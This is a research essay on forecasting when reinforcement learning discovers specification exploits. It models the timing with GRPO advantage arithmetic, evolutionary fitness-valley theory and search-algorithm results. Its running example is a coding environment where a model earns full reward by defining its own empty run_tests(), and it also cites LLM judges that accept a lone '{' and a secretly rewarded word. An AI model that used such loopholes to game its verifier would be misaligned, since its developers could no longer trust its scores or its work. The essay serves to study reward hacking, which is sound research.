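# Predicting when reinforcement learning will discover specification exploits

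## What it means for training to discover an exploit

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that it behaves in high-scoring ways more often. Developers use this method to teach language models mathematics and programming, among many other things. The score is only a proxy for what the designer wants, so a system can score highly without achieving it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts its formal treatment of the problem by citing an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the course.

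Behaviour like the boat's, which earns a high score while failing the task the designer intended, is a *specification exploit*, or *exploit* for short. Using one is *reward hacking*. According to *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, which hosts training runs, researchers learned much of what they know about exploits by working backwards after a trained model misbehaved. Forecasting would mean predicting, before a run starts, which exploits the model will find and how soon. Evolutionary biologists ask a similar question about adaptations, and their picture of populations climbing fitness landscapes is one candidate theory. A simpler approach starts by counting how often a model already produces an exploit by chance.

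### A coding model that can write its own test

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a training environment that makes a good running example. A language model receives a problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the answer, but does not show the function. The environment runs the answer against a proper test suite, typically with dozens of checks. The flaw is that if the answer defines its own `run_tests()`, the environment runs that too. The reward is 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes either the proper suite or the model's own function. A useless program with a `run_tests()` that checks nothing therefore earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution.

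The model here is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A *rollout* is one sampled answer. The *verifier* is the code that scores the rollout (in other settings, it is a language model acting as judge), and the score is the *proxy reward*. The intended objective, a program that solves the problem, enters the training loop only through this reward.

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Policy-gradient methods decide how to change $\theta$ by averaging, over sampled answers, the quantity

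$$A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely. The *advantage* $A(y)$ measures how far the answer's reward is above or below a baseline. A positive advantage pushes the answer's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The average includes only answers that the policy sampled, so a perfect exploit that appears in no rollout has no direct effect on training. Its probability can still drift, because all answers share the same parameters.

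Most of the forecasting experiments use one version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the policy should do and uses the prediction as its baseline. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with its siblings. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts. Deng and colleagues take 16 by default.
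2. Sample a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy. With 16 answers per prompt, that makes 256 rollouts.
3. Run the verifier on every rollout to get its reward $r_i$.
4. Within each group, compute $A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. Update the policy, giving every token of a rollout that rollout's advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

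Suppose that on a hard problem, 15 of the 16 answers compile but fail the tests, earning 0.5 each. The sixteenth also fails the real tests, but it happens to define an empty `run_tests()` and earns 3.5. The group mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the exploit gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. On an easy problem where 12 honest answers also earn 3.5 and three fail, the exploit's advantage drops to 0.48, and each honest answer gets the same advantage.

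Part of that contrast comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division raises advantages on prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. Some variants of GRPO omit it, but the exploit would still do better on the hard problem, by 2.81 to 0.56. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that if all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. It also notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

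### Nearly every proxy admits an exploit

Skalse and colleagues gave the gap between proxy and intention a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

This means that some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, there is no such reversal, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

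The robot either cleans a room or does not, whereas a language model chooses its outputs by probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and if two non-constant linear functions never rank a pair of points in opposite orders within an open region, they must rank all points in it identically.

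Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), object that this condition is too restrictive to separate good proxies from bad ones. Their alternative definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition fits ordinary usage better, but it concerns the best possible policy under the proxy, and a training run may stop far short of that policy.

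Neither definition depends on whether training finds the exploit. The `run_tests()` reward is hackable as soon as the designer writes it, even if no model ever exploits it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that later work weigh it by the probability of encountering the offending policies during optimisation, which is the probability a forecaster needs.

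### Three stages of discovery

For an exploit to dominate a training run, the policy must be able to produce it, a rollout must contain it and earn the reward, and reinforcement must then make it common. An exploit can fail at any of these stages, and the reasons differ by stage.

A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so its ability to produce an exploit is a matter of degree. The useful measure is the exploit's *propensity*, the probability that the policy produces it before training starts. Sampling settings can cut this to zero. Deng and colleagues sample only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability at each point, so an exploit that needs a token outside that set cannot appear. Propensity differs from what a model can do on request. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes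 two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits that each found about 35% of a new set when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Training samples what a model does under the training prompt, so the rates without the instruction are the relevant ones for an ordinary run.

The model also does not need to intend an exploit to discover one. In a later study, EleutherAI searched the written reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At one checkpoint early in training, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits contained no such word; it was benign, and the code happened to fool the checker. At a later checkpoint, only a sixth of 192 exploits lacked such a word. The study used supervised fine-tuning on exploits, and the pattern may differ under reinforcement learning, but the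 result is a reason not to picture discovery as a moment of insight.

The middle stage depends on the verifier as well as the policy. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. They point out that training can reinforce such a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. An exploit's *acceptance rate* is the share of cases in which the verifier rewards it. In the coding example, a home-made `run_tests()` that crashes earns no more reward than an honest attempt that fails.

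Let $p$ be the chance that a single rollout both contains the exploit and earns the reward. If rollouts are independent and $p$ stays fixed, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}.$$

If $p = 0.00001$, or one in a hundred thousand, a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each, the size that Lyu and colleagues use, has $n = 76{,}800$ rollouts and an expected 0.77 hits. The chance of at least one hit is about 54%. In the same run, an exploit ten times rarer has a 7% chance of turning up, and one ten times more common is almost certain to. Reaching a 95% chance at the original rate would take about 300,000 rollouts, or roughly 1,170 steps.

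The assumptions are reasonable only before the first hit. Until a rollout earns reward through the exploit, training doesn't reinforce it directly, although training on other answers can raise or lower $p$. The probability of the exploit also varies between prompts, but when all the probabilities are small, only their average matters. EleutherAI infers that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is many orders of magnitude too low for the number of completions, but cautions that the estimate may have missed another, more likely hack.

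A model can produce an exploit during training without the exploit taking hold. When Lyu and colleagues trained their unmodified model against a judge known to be easy to fool, it produced five exploit responses in 76,800 samples, and the exploit rate never rose substantially. In the runs where an exploit took hold, they had deliberately raised its starting frequency, and the model still produced between 234 and 804 rewarded exploit responses first. Those counts probably depend on the learning rate and group size. Even so, they suggest that an exploit needs hundreds of rewarded responses to take hold, whereas the formula above covers only the first.

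In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide the process differently. They planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and distinguished each bias's *discoverability* from its *exploitability*. They measure discoverability by the training step at which hacking becomes visible, and exploitability by how fast it grows afterwards. By then, reinforcement has already been acting on the hack for a while, so their "discoverability" combines the wait for a first hit with the early part of amplification.

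### Whether, which first, and when

A forecast can answer three questions. The first is *whether* a run will come to use an exploit, which makes sense only for a stated length of training, since the chance of a first hit tends to one as $n$ grows for any $p$ above zero. Within realistic training budgets, models often don't come to use an exploit. EleutherAI gave Qwen models coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit available and hints in the problem text, tried many variations of reinforcement learning, and found that the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Wang and colleagues saw no hacking in two of their eight settings. They suspect that the favoured behaviours were too rare and that longer training might have turned them up, but we can't determine from a finished run whether more training would have led to hacking.

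Predicting *which* exploit comes first means ranking the candidates. Lyu and colleagues study this for 14 patterns competing within the same run. A forecaster can get the order right and still be badly wrong about the dates. Predicting *when* an exploit takes over is harder because the date depends on the whole *training recipe*, meaning the starting policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate can take longer to reach widespread hacking than one with a lower rate. They forecast a distribution of dates because repeated runs of the same recipe also differ.

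The *onset* of an exploit is the training step at which it first appears in more than a stated share of rollouts. Researchers choose both the share and what they count to suit the purpose of each study.

| Study | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Training rollouts that exploit the loophole or try to | At least half of rollouts |
| Lyu and colleagues | Wrong answers that the judge accepts, checked every 10 steps | 5 percentage points above the starting rate, at two checks in a row |
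| Wang and colleagues | The excess of the biased score over the clean one, and the share of high-scoring answers with the shortcut | Both above set levels; the commonest date over 12 pairs of levels |
| Prime Intellect | Responses containing a secretly rewarded word | Half of responses |
| EleutherAI | Successful exploits of a given type | More than 10% of generations at any point in training |

These choices can change whether, and when, a run counts as hacking. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and in 47.7% at step 100, when the run ended. The run had no onset under the company's own threshold but was a clear case of hacking under EleutherAI's 10% threshold. For one bias that Wang and colleagues planted, a preference for a certain output format, the onset ranges from step 301 to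 step 443 across the 12 pairs of levels, while for another the range is six steps. Deng and colleagues count rollouts that solve the problem correctly but also write a rigged `run_tests()`, which Lyu and colleagues' rule would exclude because it requires a wrong answer. If hacking never reaches the halfway mark in a run, Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset, so a late onset in their data can mean that hacking never became dominant.

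## How evolving populations cross fitness valleys

An exploit might appear late in training because it needs several changes of behaviour, none of which increases the reward on its own. For almost a century, evolutionary biologists have studied an equivalent problem, in which a better design is two or three mutations away but the designs in between are no better than the current one, or worse. Their theory describes how the time a population takes to cross such a gap depends on the population's size. Training a policy may or may not involve gaps of this kind, and stating that question precisely requires the biologists' definitions.

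### Peaks, valleys and detours

Sewall Wright presented the fitness landscape in 1932 to explain a mathematical theory of evolution to biologists in general, as Dietrich and Skipper recount in *A Shifting Terrain* (2015). Each possible combination of genes, or *genotype*, is a point on a map, and genotypes that differ by one genetic change are next to each other. The height of a point is the genotype's *fitness*, roughly how well its carriers reproduce. Wright drew a two-dimensional contour map with hills and hollows, but he estimated that a species has on the order of $10^{1000}$ possible gene combinations, so a faithful map would need thousands of dimensions.

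The modern definition doesn't use the picture. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012), a paper on search algorithms, defines a *fitness landscape* as a triple $(S, \mathcal{N}, f)$, where $S$ is a set of candidates, $\mathcal{N}$ is a rule that lists each candidate's neighbours, and $f$ gives each candidate a score. The neighbourhood can be "any notion of accessibility", according to *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025). So whether a search gets stuck depends on what counts as a single step. For example, a gap of two mutations is no obstacle if one step can change two genes.

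A *local optimum* is a candidate that scores at least as high as all its neighbours, though a better candidate exists farther away. If every route to the better candidate passes through worse ones, those worse candidates form a *fitness valley*. A *plateau* is a connected set of candidates with equal scores, and a route through it is a *neutral path*. A search can move along a plateau without lowering its score, but the score doesn't indicate which way to go.

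Valleys come from interactions between genes. Suppose the original genotype, *ab*, has fitness 1.00. Mutation A alone lowers it to 0.99, and so does mutation B alone, but the two together raise it to 1.10. Biologists call it *epistasis* when a mutation's effect depends on other genes, and *sign epistasis* when those genes determine whether the mutation helps or harms. Here the sign epistasis is *reciprocal*, because each mutation is harmful alone but beneficial when the other is present. In a 1931 letter to the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, Wright predicted a "very humpy" landscape because of such mutations, "deleterious individually producing a harmonious result in combination".

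Fisher doubted that there would be many separate peaks. He thought the number of stable peaks falls as the number of dimensions grows, because more dimensions offer more ways up. For example, a third mutation, C, might raise fitness to 1.02 alone, to 1.04 with A, and to 1.06 with both A and B. The population can then go from *ab* to C, add A, add B, and finally lose C to reach 1.10, with fitness rising at every step. This route avoids the valley between *ab* and *AB*, which is still there. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) starts from an earlier proof that a landscape with several peaks must contain reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere, but that containing it does not guarantee several peaks.

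Simple arithmetic partly supports both Wright and Fisher. Imagine $L$ genes with two variants each, and give every genotype an independent random fitness. Each genotype has $L$ neighbours, so the chance that it is fitter than all of them, and is therefore a peak where a population can get stuck, is $1/(L+1)$. Going from ten genes to twenty lowers this chance from one in 11 to one in 21, but it also raises the number of genotypes from about a thousand to about a million, so the expected number of peaks rises from 93 to about 50,000. Real landscapes aren't random in this way, and how often a population meets a true valley has to be measured.

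### Two routes across

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) analyses a population of $N$ asexual individuals. The original type has fitness 1. One mutation lowers fitness to $1-d$, and adding a second raises it to $1+s$. Individuals of the original type acquire the first mutation at rate $m_0$ per generation, and individuals with the first mutation acquire the second at rate $m$ per generation.

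In a small population, the usual route is *sequential fixation*. Some individuals leave more offspring than others by pure luck, an effect that biologists call *genetic drift*, and a harmful mutation occasionally spreads to the whole population this way. Everyone is then at the bottom of the valley, and the second mutation takes the population up the other side. For a single new mutant with deficit $d$, the standard formula for the chance of taking over is

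$$\frac{e^{2d}-1}{e^{2Nd}-1},$$

which approaches $1/N$ as $d$ goes to zero. With a deficit of 1%, the chance is about 0.3% in a population of 100, against 1% for a harmless mutation. In a population of 1,000 it is about four in a hundred billion. Large populations therefore almost never cross a valley of this depth by moving into it as a whole.

Populations can also cross a fitness valley by *stochastic tunnelling*. An individual with the first mutation leaves a small lineage that would normally die out, but one of its members acquires the second mutation before that happens, and the offspring of this double mutant take over. Most of the population never carries the first mutation alone.

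Weissman and colleagues explain the odds with a rough argument. On a plateau, where $d = 0$, a new lineage has a chance of about $1/T$ of surviving for more than $T$ generations. If it does, it reaches a size of about $T$, and $T$ individuals over $T$ generations provide about $T^2$ opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity has a probability of about $ms$ of producing a double mutant that survives. Success becomes likely once $T^2$ reaches $1/(ms)$, so the chance that a lineage lasts long enough is about $\sqrt{ms}$. If the intermediate is clearly harmful, selection stops the lineage from growing much beyond $1/d$ individuals. The lineage has a chance of about $d$ of reaching that size, which provides about $1/d^2$ opportunities, so its overall chance of success is about $ms/d$.

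Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give a formula that covers both cases:

$$p_v = -d + \sqrt{d^2 + 4ms}.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that an intermediate mutant's lineage produces a successful double mutant. Intermediate mutants arise at a rate of $N m_0$ per generation, so the expected wait for one whose lineage succeeds is $1/(N m_0 p_v)$ generations. This resembles the calculation for the first rewarded rollout of an exploit, with mutants in place of rollouts.

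For a population of 10,000, with both mutation rates at 0.00001 and a final benefit of $s = 0.1$, the formula gives these waits:

| Deficit of the intermediate, $d$ | Success probability, $p_v$ | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plateau) | 0.0020 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 8,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 50,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.000020 | 500,000 |

The deficit starts to matter at around $2\sqrt{ms}$, which is 0.002 here. A much shallower valley behaves like a plateau, because the lineage succeeds or dies out before selection has much effect on it. In deeper valleys, the wait grows roughly in proportion to the depth. Weissman and colleagues' formula gives half the crossing rate, because in their model a beneficial mutant survives with probability of about $s$, while Ochs and Desai use $2s$. Using the Weissman formula would double every wait in the table and leave the comparisons between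 rows unchanged.

These waits are averages, and individual crossing times vary widely. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) notes that the time to cross by tunnelling is exponentially distributed. With a mean of 50,500 generations, one population in ten would cross within about 5,300 generations, and one in ten would not have crossed after 116,000. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly could not narrow this range. There would also be little warning, since the successful lineage in this example typically exists for only about 100 generations before it produces the double mutant. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) also describes crossings as very rare but fast when conditions vary over time.

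### Population size and population structure

Larger populations tunnel faster because they produce more mutants, but a very small population can cross a valley faster than a medium-sized one. With a deficit of 0.01 and the other values as before, tunnelling becomes the more likely route above roughly 230 individuals, compared with about 500 on a plateau. A population of 100 crosses the valley by sequential fixation in about 320,000 generations on average. A population of 500 takes about a million, because it is too large to drift into the valley and produces too few mutants to tunnel quickly.

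Wright believed that evolution works best in a species split into partly isolated groups, and Bitbol and Schwab worked out when splitting speeds up a crossing. The groups must be small enough to cross by sequential fixation. By the formulas above, an undivided population of 1,000 would take about 505,000 generations to cross the example valley. If it were split into ten groups of 100, the fastest group should cross in roughly 35,000. Splitting doesn't help if the groups are large enough to tunnel, because each of ten groups has a tenth of the mutants and so takes ten times as long, which cancels the advantage of having ten groups. Migration must also be rare enough for the groups to drift separately, yet frequent enough to spread the final mutation from the group where it arises. Wright's theory included other effects that Bitbol and Schwab leave out, such as successful groups growing and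 sending out more migrants.

A valley's width, meaning the number of mutations needed to cross it, matters as well as its depth. Suppose the benefit requires three mutations, each occurring at a rate of 0.00001. If the intermediates are neutral, Weissman and colleagues' formula gives a first mutant a success probability of 0.0001, only ten times lower than when two mutations are needed. The drop is this small because lineages large enough to produce the second mutation many times aren't much rarer than lineages that produce it once. But if each intermediate has a fitness deficit of 0.01, needing a third mutation makes success about a thousand times less likely. The neutral figure applies only to populations well above 10,000, because in smaller ones the first mutation tends to take over the population before the others appear.

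All of this assumes a constant population size, known and unchanging fitness values, and negligible mutation back to the original type. The formula for the wait also assumes that fewer than one intermediate mutant arises per generation ($N m_0 < 1$; it is 0.1 in the example). Above that rate, several promising lineages can compete at once. Weissman and colleagues tested their predictions against 500 simulated populations per parameter set and found excellent agreement for two-mutation valleys, except near $N m_0 = 1$, where the predictions were accurate only to about 30%.

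The absence of sex is a more serious restriction. With sex, two individuals that each carry one mutation can have offspring with both, but sex can also separate the two mutations again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher report in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a low rate of genetic mixing can shorten the crossing time by up to several orders of magnitude. When the population is large, the rate of mixing is high and the intermediates are substantially harmful, the crossing time grows exponentially with population size, so the population effectively never acquires the adaptation.

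A real gene also has many possible routes. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, simulated populations of 200 genes, each encoding a simplified protein of 16 amino acids, and traced the ancestry of sampled genes. Over 25,600 generations, about 3% of the genes had crossed a valley in which fitness fell by about 0.07. Nelson and Grishin extrapolate to about 10% for genes with twice the mutation rate. Fairly deep crossings therefore seem common, but the deepest were mostly a harmful change followed by a change back to a similar amino acid at the same site, which is closer to a repair than to the discovery of a new design.

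### When an easier improvement is available

So far, the population could gain fitness only by crossing the valley. Ochs and Desai add a competing mutation that brings a smaller benefit immediately. They assume that it doesn't combine with the valley mutations, so if it takes over the population, the fitter double mutant can no longer evolve. They then ask how often the double mutant takes over instead.

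In the running example, with a deficit of 0.01 and a final benefit of 0.1, let the competing mutation bring a benefit of 0.05 and arise at the same rate of 0.00001. Ochs and Desai's formulas give the following chances:

| Population size | Chance of crossing the valley instead of taking the easy step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% |
| 4,000,000 | 51% |

In a population of ten, drift is so strong that a slightly harmful mutation spreads almost as easily as a beneficial one. By 1,000, selection is effective and the population has to tunnel, meaning that a second mutation must arise while the harmful intermediate is still rare. An easy mutant then has about a 10% chance of taking over, while an intermediate mutant has a 0.02% chance of leading to the better design. Adding individuals produces more of both mutants, so at first it hardly changes these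 odds. In populations of millions, some intermediates are always present, and the easy mutation still needs many generations to spread. A double mutant often appears in the meantime and outcompetes it.

Ochs and Desai call populations of intermediate size the most "greedy". They simulated 1,000 populations for each set of parameters and saw the same fall and rise in the chance of crossing as population size increased. For the largest populations, they derive the chance of crossing as $1 - e^{-2N\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ combines the mutation rates with the fitness lost and gained. This formula matched simulations across a wide range of parameter values.

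The result bears on which adaptation comes first as well as when. More search doesn't steadily favour the better design, and the waiting time for a valley crossing can be badly misleading if an easier adaptation is available. This pattern depends on the two options excluding each other. If the population could take the easy step and still reach the better design later, the easy step would only delay that design. With many competing options, Ochs and Desai add up the rates for each kind, which works only while successful mutants are rare enough that they seldom interfere with each other.

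### Searches that refuse to go downhill

Computer scientists study the same problem in search algorithms, where they can choose the rule for accepting a change. Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, compared three algorithms that each keep a single string of $n$ bits, alter it at random, and decide whether to keep the altered version:

- The (1+1) EA, a simple evolutionary algorithm, flips each bit with probability $1/n$ and never accepts a worse string.
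- The Metropolis algorithm flips one bit at a time. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a loss of size $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ makes it more tolerant.
- Strong Selection Weak Mutation, or SSWM, also flips one bit at a time. Its acceptance rule is the population-genetic formula for the chance that a new mutation takes over, so it sometimes accepts losses and sometimes rejects improvements.

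Strong selection, weak mutation (SSWM) in effect models sequential fixation. It applies when mutations are so rare that the population nearly always consists of a single genotype.

The (1+1) EA has to clear the valley in one jump, because it rejects every string inside, so the valley's depth makes no difference to it. With 100 bits, a jump that flips two particular bits takes about 27,000 attempts on average, and one that flips five takes about 26 billion. Metropolis can walk through the valley. Its acceptance probabilities on the way down multiply to $e^{-\alpha D}$ for a total drop of $D$, however many steps the drop takes. A longer slope gives the walk more chances to turn back, but this adds far less time than extra depth does. Oliveto and colleagues prove that the running time of the (1+1) EA grows exponentially with the valley's effective length (the stretch of worse strings it has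 to jump), while the running times of Metropolis and SSWM depend mainly on depth.

When a population tunnels across a valley, each additional harmful intermediate multiplies the probability of success by roughly $m/d$. The wait therefore grows exponentially with the number of intermediates, but only in proportion to the deficit of each one.

The proof relies on a special landscape. Oliveto and colleagues placed their valleys along a single winding path of strings and gave every string off the path a fitness of minus infinity, which rules out the detours that Fisher expected. They also limited Metropolis and SSWM to one-bit changes to isolate the effect of accepting losses. Accepting losses has helped much less on other test functions. Earlier work on the Cliff function found only a small speed-up for SSWM over the (1+1) EA, and on a symmetric valley, Metropolis and the (1+1) EA performed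 about equally well for large problems.

The (1+1) EA also shows that whether a landscape has local optima depends on which strings count as neighbours. It can flip any set of bits in one step, so strictly speaking every string is a neighbour of every other and the landscape has no local optima. It can still need billions of attempts to cross a five-bit gap, because the required jump is extremely improbable.

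## Whether the return of a policy has valleys or only plateaus

Whether reinforcement learning has to cross fitness valleys depends on what counts as a point in the landscape. There are at least four ways to define a point in a training run, and the answer differs among them. A simplified version of the `run_tests()` loophole shows why. Suppose an honest program earns 0.6 on average. The model can instead start writing its own test function. The exploit earns 1 if the model finishes the function correctly, but a mistake crashes the program and earns 0.

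### One exploit in four spaces

In the space of programs, two programs are neighbours if they differ by one edit. A half-finished exploit lies between the honest program and the full exploit and scores worse than both, so a fitness valley separates them unless another sequence of edits avoids the drop in score. During training, however, the policy writes every answer from scratch, so it can produce the complete exploit in a single rollout, much as a tunnelling population produces a double mutant before the intermediate has spread.

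Training changes the policy, so the space of policies is a more natural choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the model starts the exploit, and $q$ the probability that it finishes correctly once it has started. Its average reward, or *return*, is

$$R = 0.6\,(1-p) + pq.$$

A policy's *state-action frequencies* also describe it, by recording how often it takes each action in each situation. In the example, the model answers honestly with frequency $1-p$, botches the exploit with frequency $p(1-q)$ and completes it with frequency $pq$. The return is 0.6 times the honest frequency plus the frequency of completed exploits. Skalse and colleagues' proof relies on this same linearity, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its geometry for problems with finitely many states and actions. The possible frequencies form a convex polytope, a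 flat-sided shape without dents, and finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over it. Such a function has no valleys, because return rises at a constant rate along the straight line from any policy's frequencies to those of the best policy.

For example, a policy with $p = q = 0.1$ has a return of 0.55. Moving a tenth of the way towards the full exploit in frequency space means using the old policy 90% of the time and the full exploit 10% of the time. The new policy has $p = 0.19$, $q = 0.57$ and a return of 0.595. The straight line in frequency space is a curve in $p$ and $q$, along which the model becomes reliable at finishing the exploit while still unlikely to start it.

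*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) uses this mixing to prove that any two policies that earn at least a given return are connected by a continuous path on which the return never drops below that level. This rules out the separate peaks that Wright imagined. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) proves that if the policy can observe the full state, every policy has a path to the optimum along which the return never falls. Neither result means that training will follow such a path.

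Gradient updates change network parameters, and one parameter can affect the model's behaviour in many situations. The network may therefore be unable to follow the straight line in frequencies, or may follow it only by taking a roundabout route through parameter space. Zeng and colleagues extend their result to one class of very large networks, but the return can have valleys when networks are smaller or more constrained.

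| Space | One point | One small step | Valleys in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | A program | One edit | Yes, at the half-finished exploit |
| Policies | A pair of values $p$ and $q$ | A small change in either | Some paths dip, but others avoid the dip |
| State-action frequencies | How often each outcome occurs | A small shift between outcomes | None |
| Network parameters | All the network's weights | One training update | Depends on the network |

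An exploit can appear late even where there are no valleys. Steepest ascent on the polytope moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, where some frequency can fall no further, and then turns to follow the boundary. The proxy reward rises on every straight segment of this path, but the true reward can rise on one and fall on the next. Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They varied how strongly the policy was optimised rather than how long it trained, so 19.3% is not an estimate of the share of training runs that would develop a late exploit.

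### An exploit that takes one choice

Suppose now that the exploit takes a single decision and earns $D$ more than the honest answer. If the policy chooses it with probability $p$, the return is the honest reward plus $pD$. This rises steadily with $p$, so there is no valley. The policy can still take a long time to learn the exploit, because of how training changes $p$.

A language model computes a number called a *logit* for each option, and the *softmax* function converts the logits into probabilities. With logits $z_E$ for the exploit and $z_H$ for the honest answer,

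$$p = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_H}}.$$

A small increase in $z_E$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times the increase, so the slope of the return is $p(1-p)D$ with respect to $z_E$ and $-p(1-p)D$ with respect to $z_H$. Gradient ascent moves each logit at a rate equal to its slope, and the gap between them therefore widens at a rate of $2p(1-p)D$. Converting that back into a change of probability brings in another factor of $p(1-p)$:

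$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2 D.$$

One factor of $p$ is there because the policy learns about the exploit only when it samples it. The other is there because a given change in the logits hardly moves a very small probability. Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half gives the takeover time:

$$T = \frac{1}{2D}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2Dp_0}.$$

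An exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to discover. This calculation assumes exact average updates, but *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves a similar bound for sampled updates. In the worst case, the time spent on a suboptimal plateau is at least proportional to one over the initial probability of the best action.

Biologists usually model competition between types with the *replicator equation*, in which a type's share grows in proportion to the share itself and to its fitness advantage over the average. For two options this gives $dp/dt = p(1-p)D$. The takeover time is $\ln((1-p_0)/p_0)/D$, which grows only logarithmically as the exploit's initial share shrinks. Policy training can in principle follow the same equation. *Natural gradient* methods rescale each update according to how much it changes the policy's behaviour, and *Demonstrating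 Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that natural gradient ascent on softmax logits gives exactly the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) established the same equivalence earlier for learning in games.

GRPO falls between the two. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares it to natural selection and derives an equation for how the balance between two kinds of answer changes during training. The paper uses a single logit, so its equations lack the factor of 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. As a result, if the verifier always rewards one kind of answer and never the other, the rate of change is proportional to $p^{1.5}(1-p)^{1.5}$, and the takeover time grows as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$.

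The table compares the three rules when an exploit always earns 1 and honest answers always earn 0. Times are in training steps multiplied by the learning rate, and they keep the factor of 2 for the plain gradient and GRPO.

| Starting probability | Plain gradient | GRPO with very large groups | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 32 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 100 | 9.2 |

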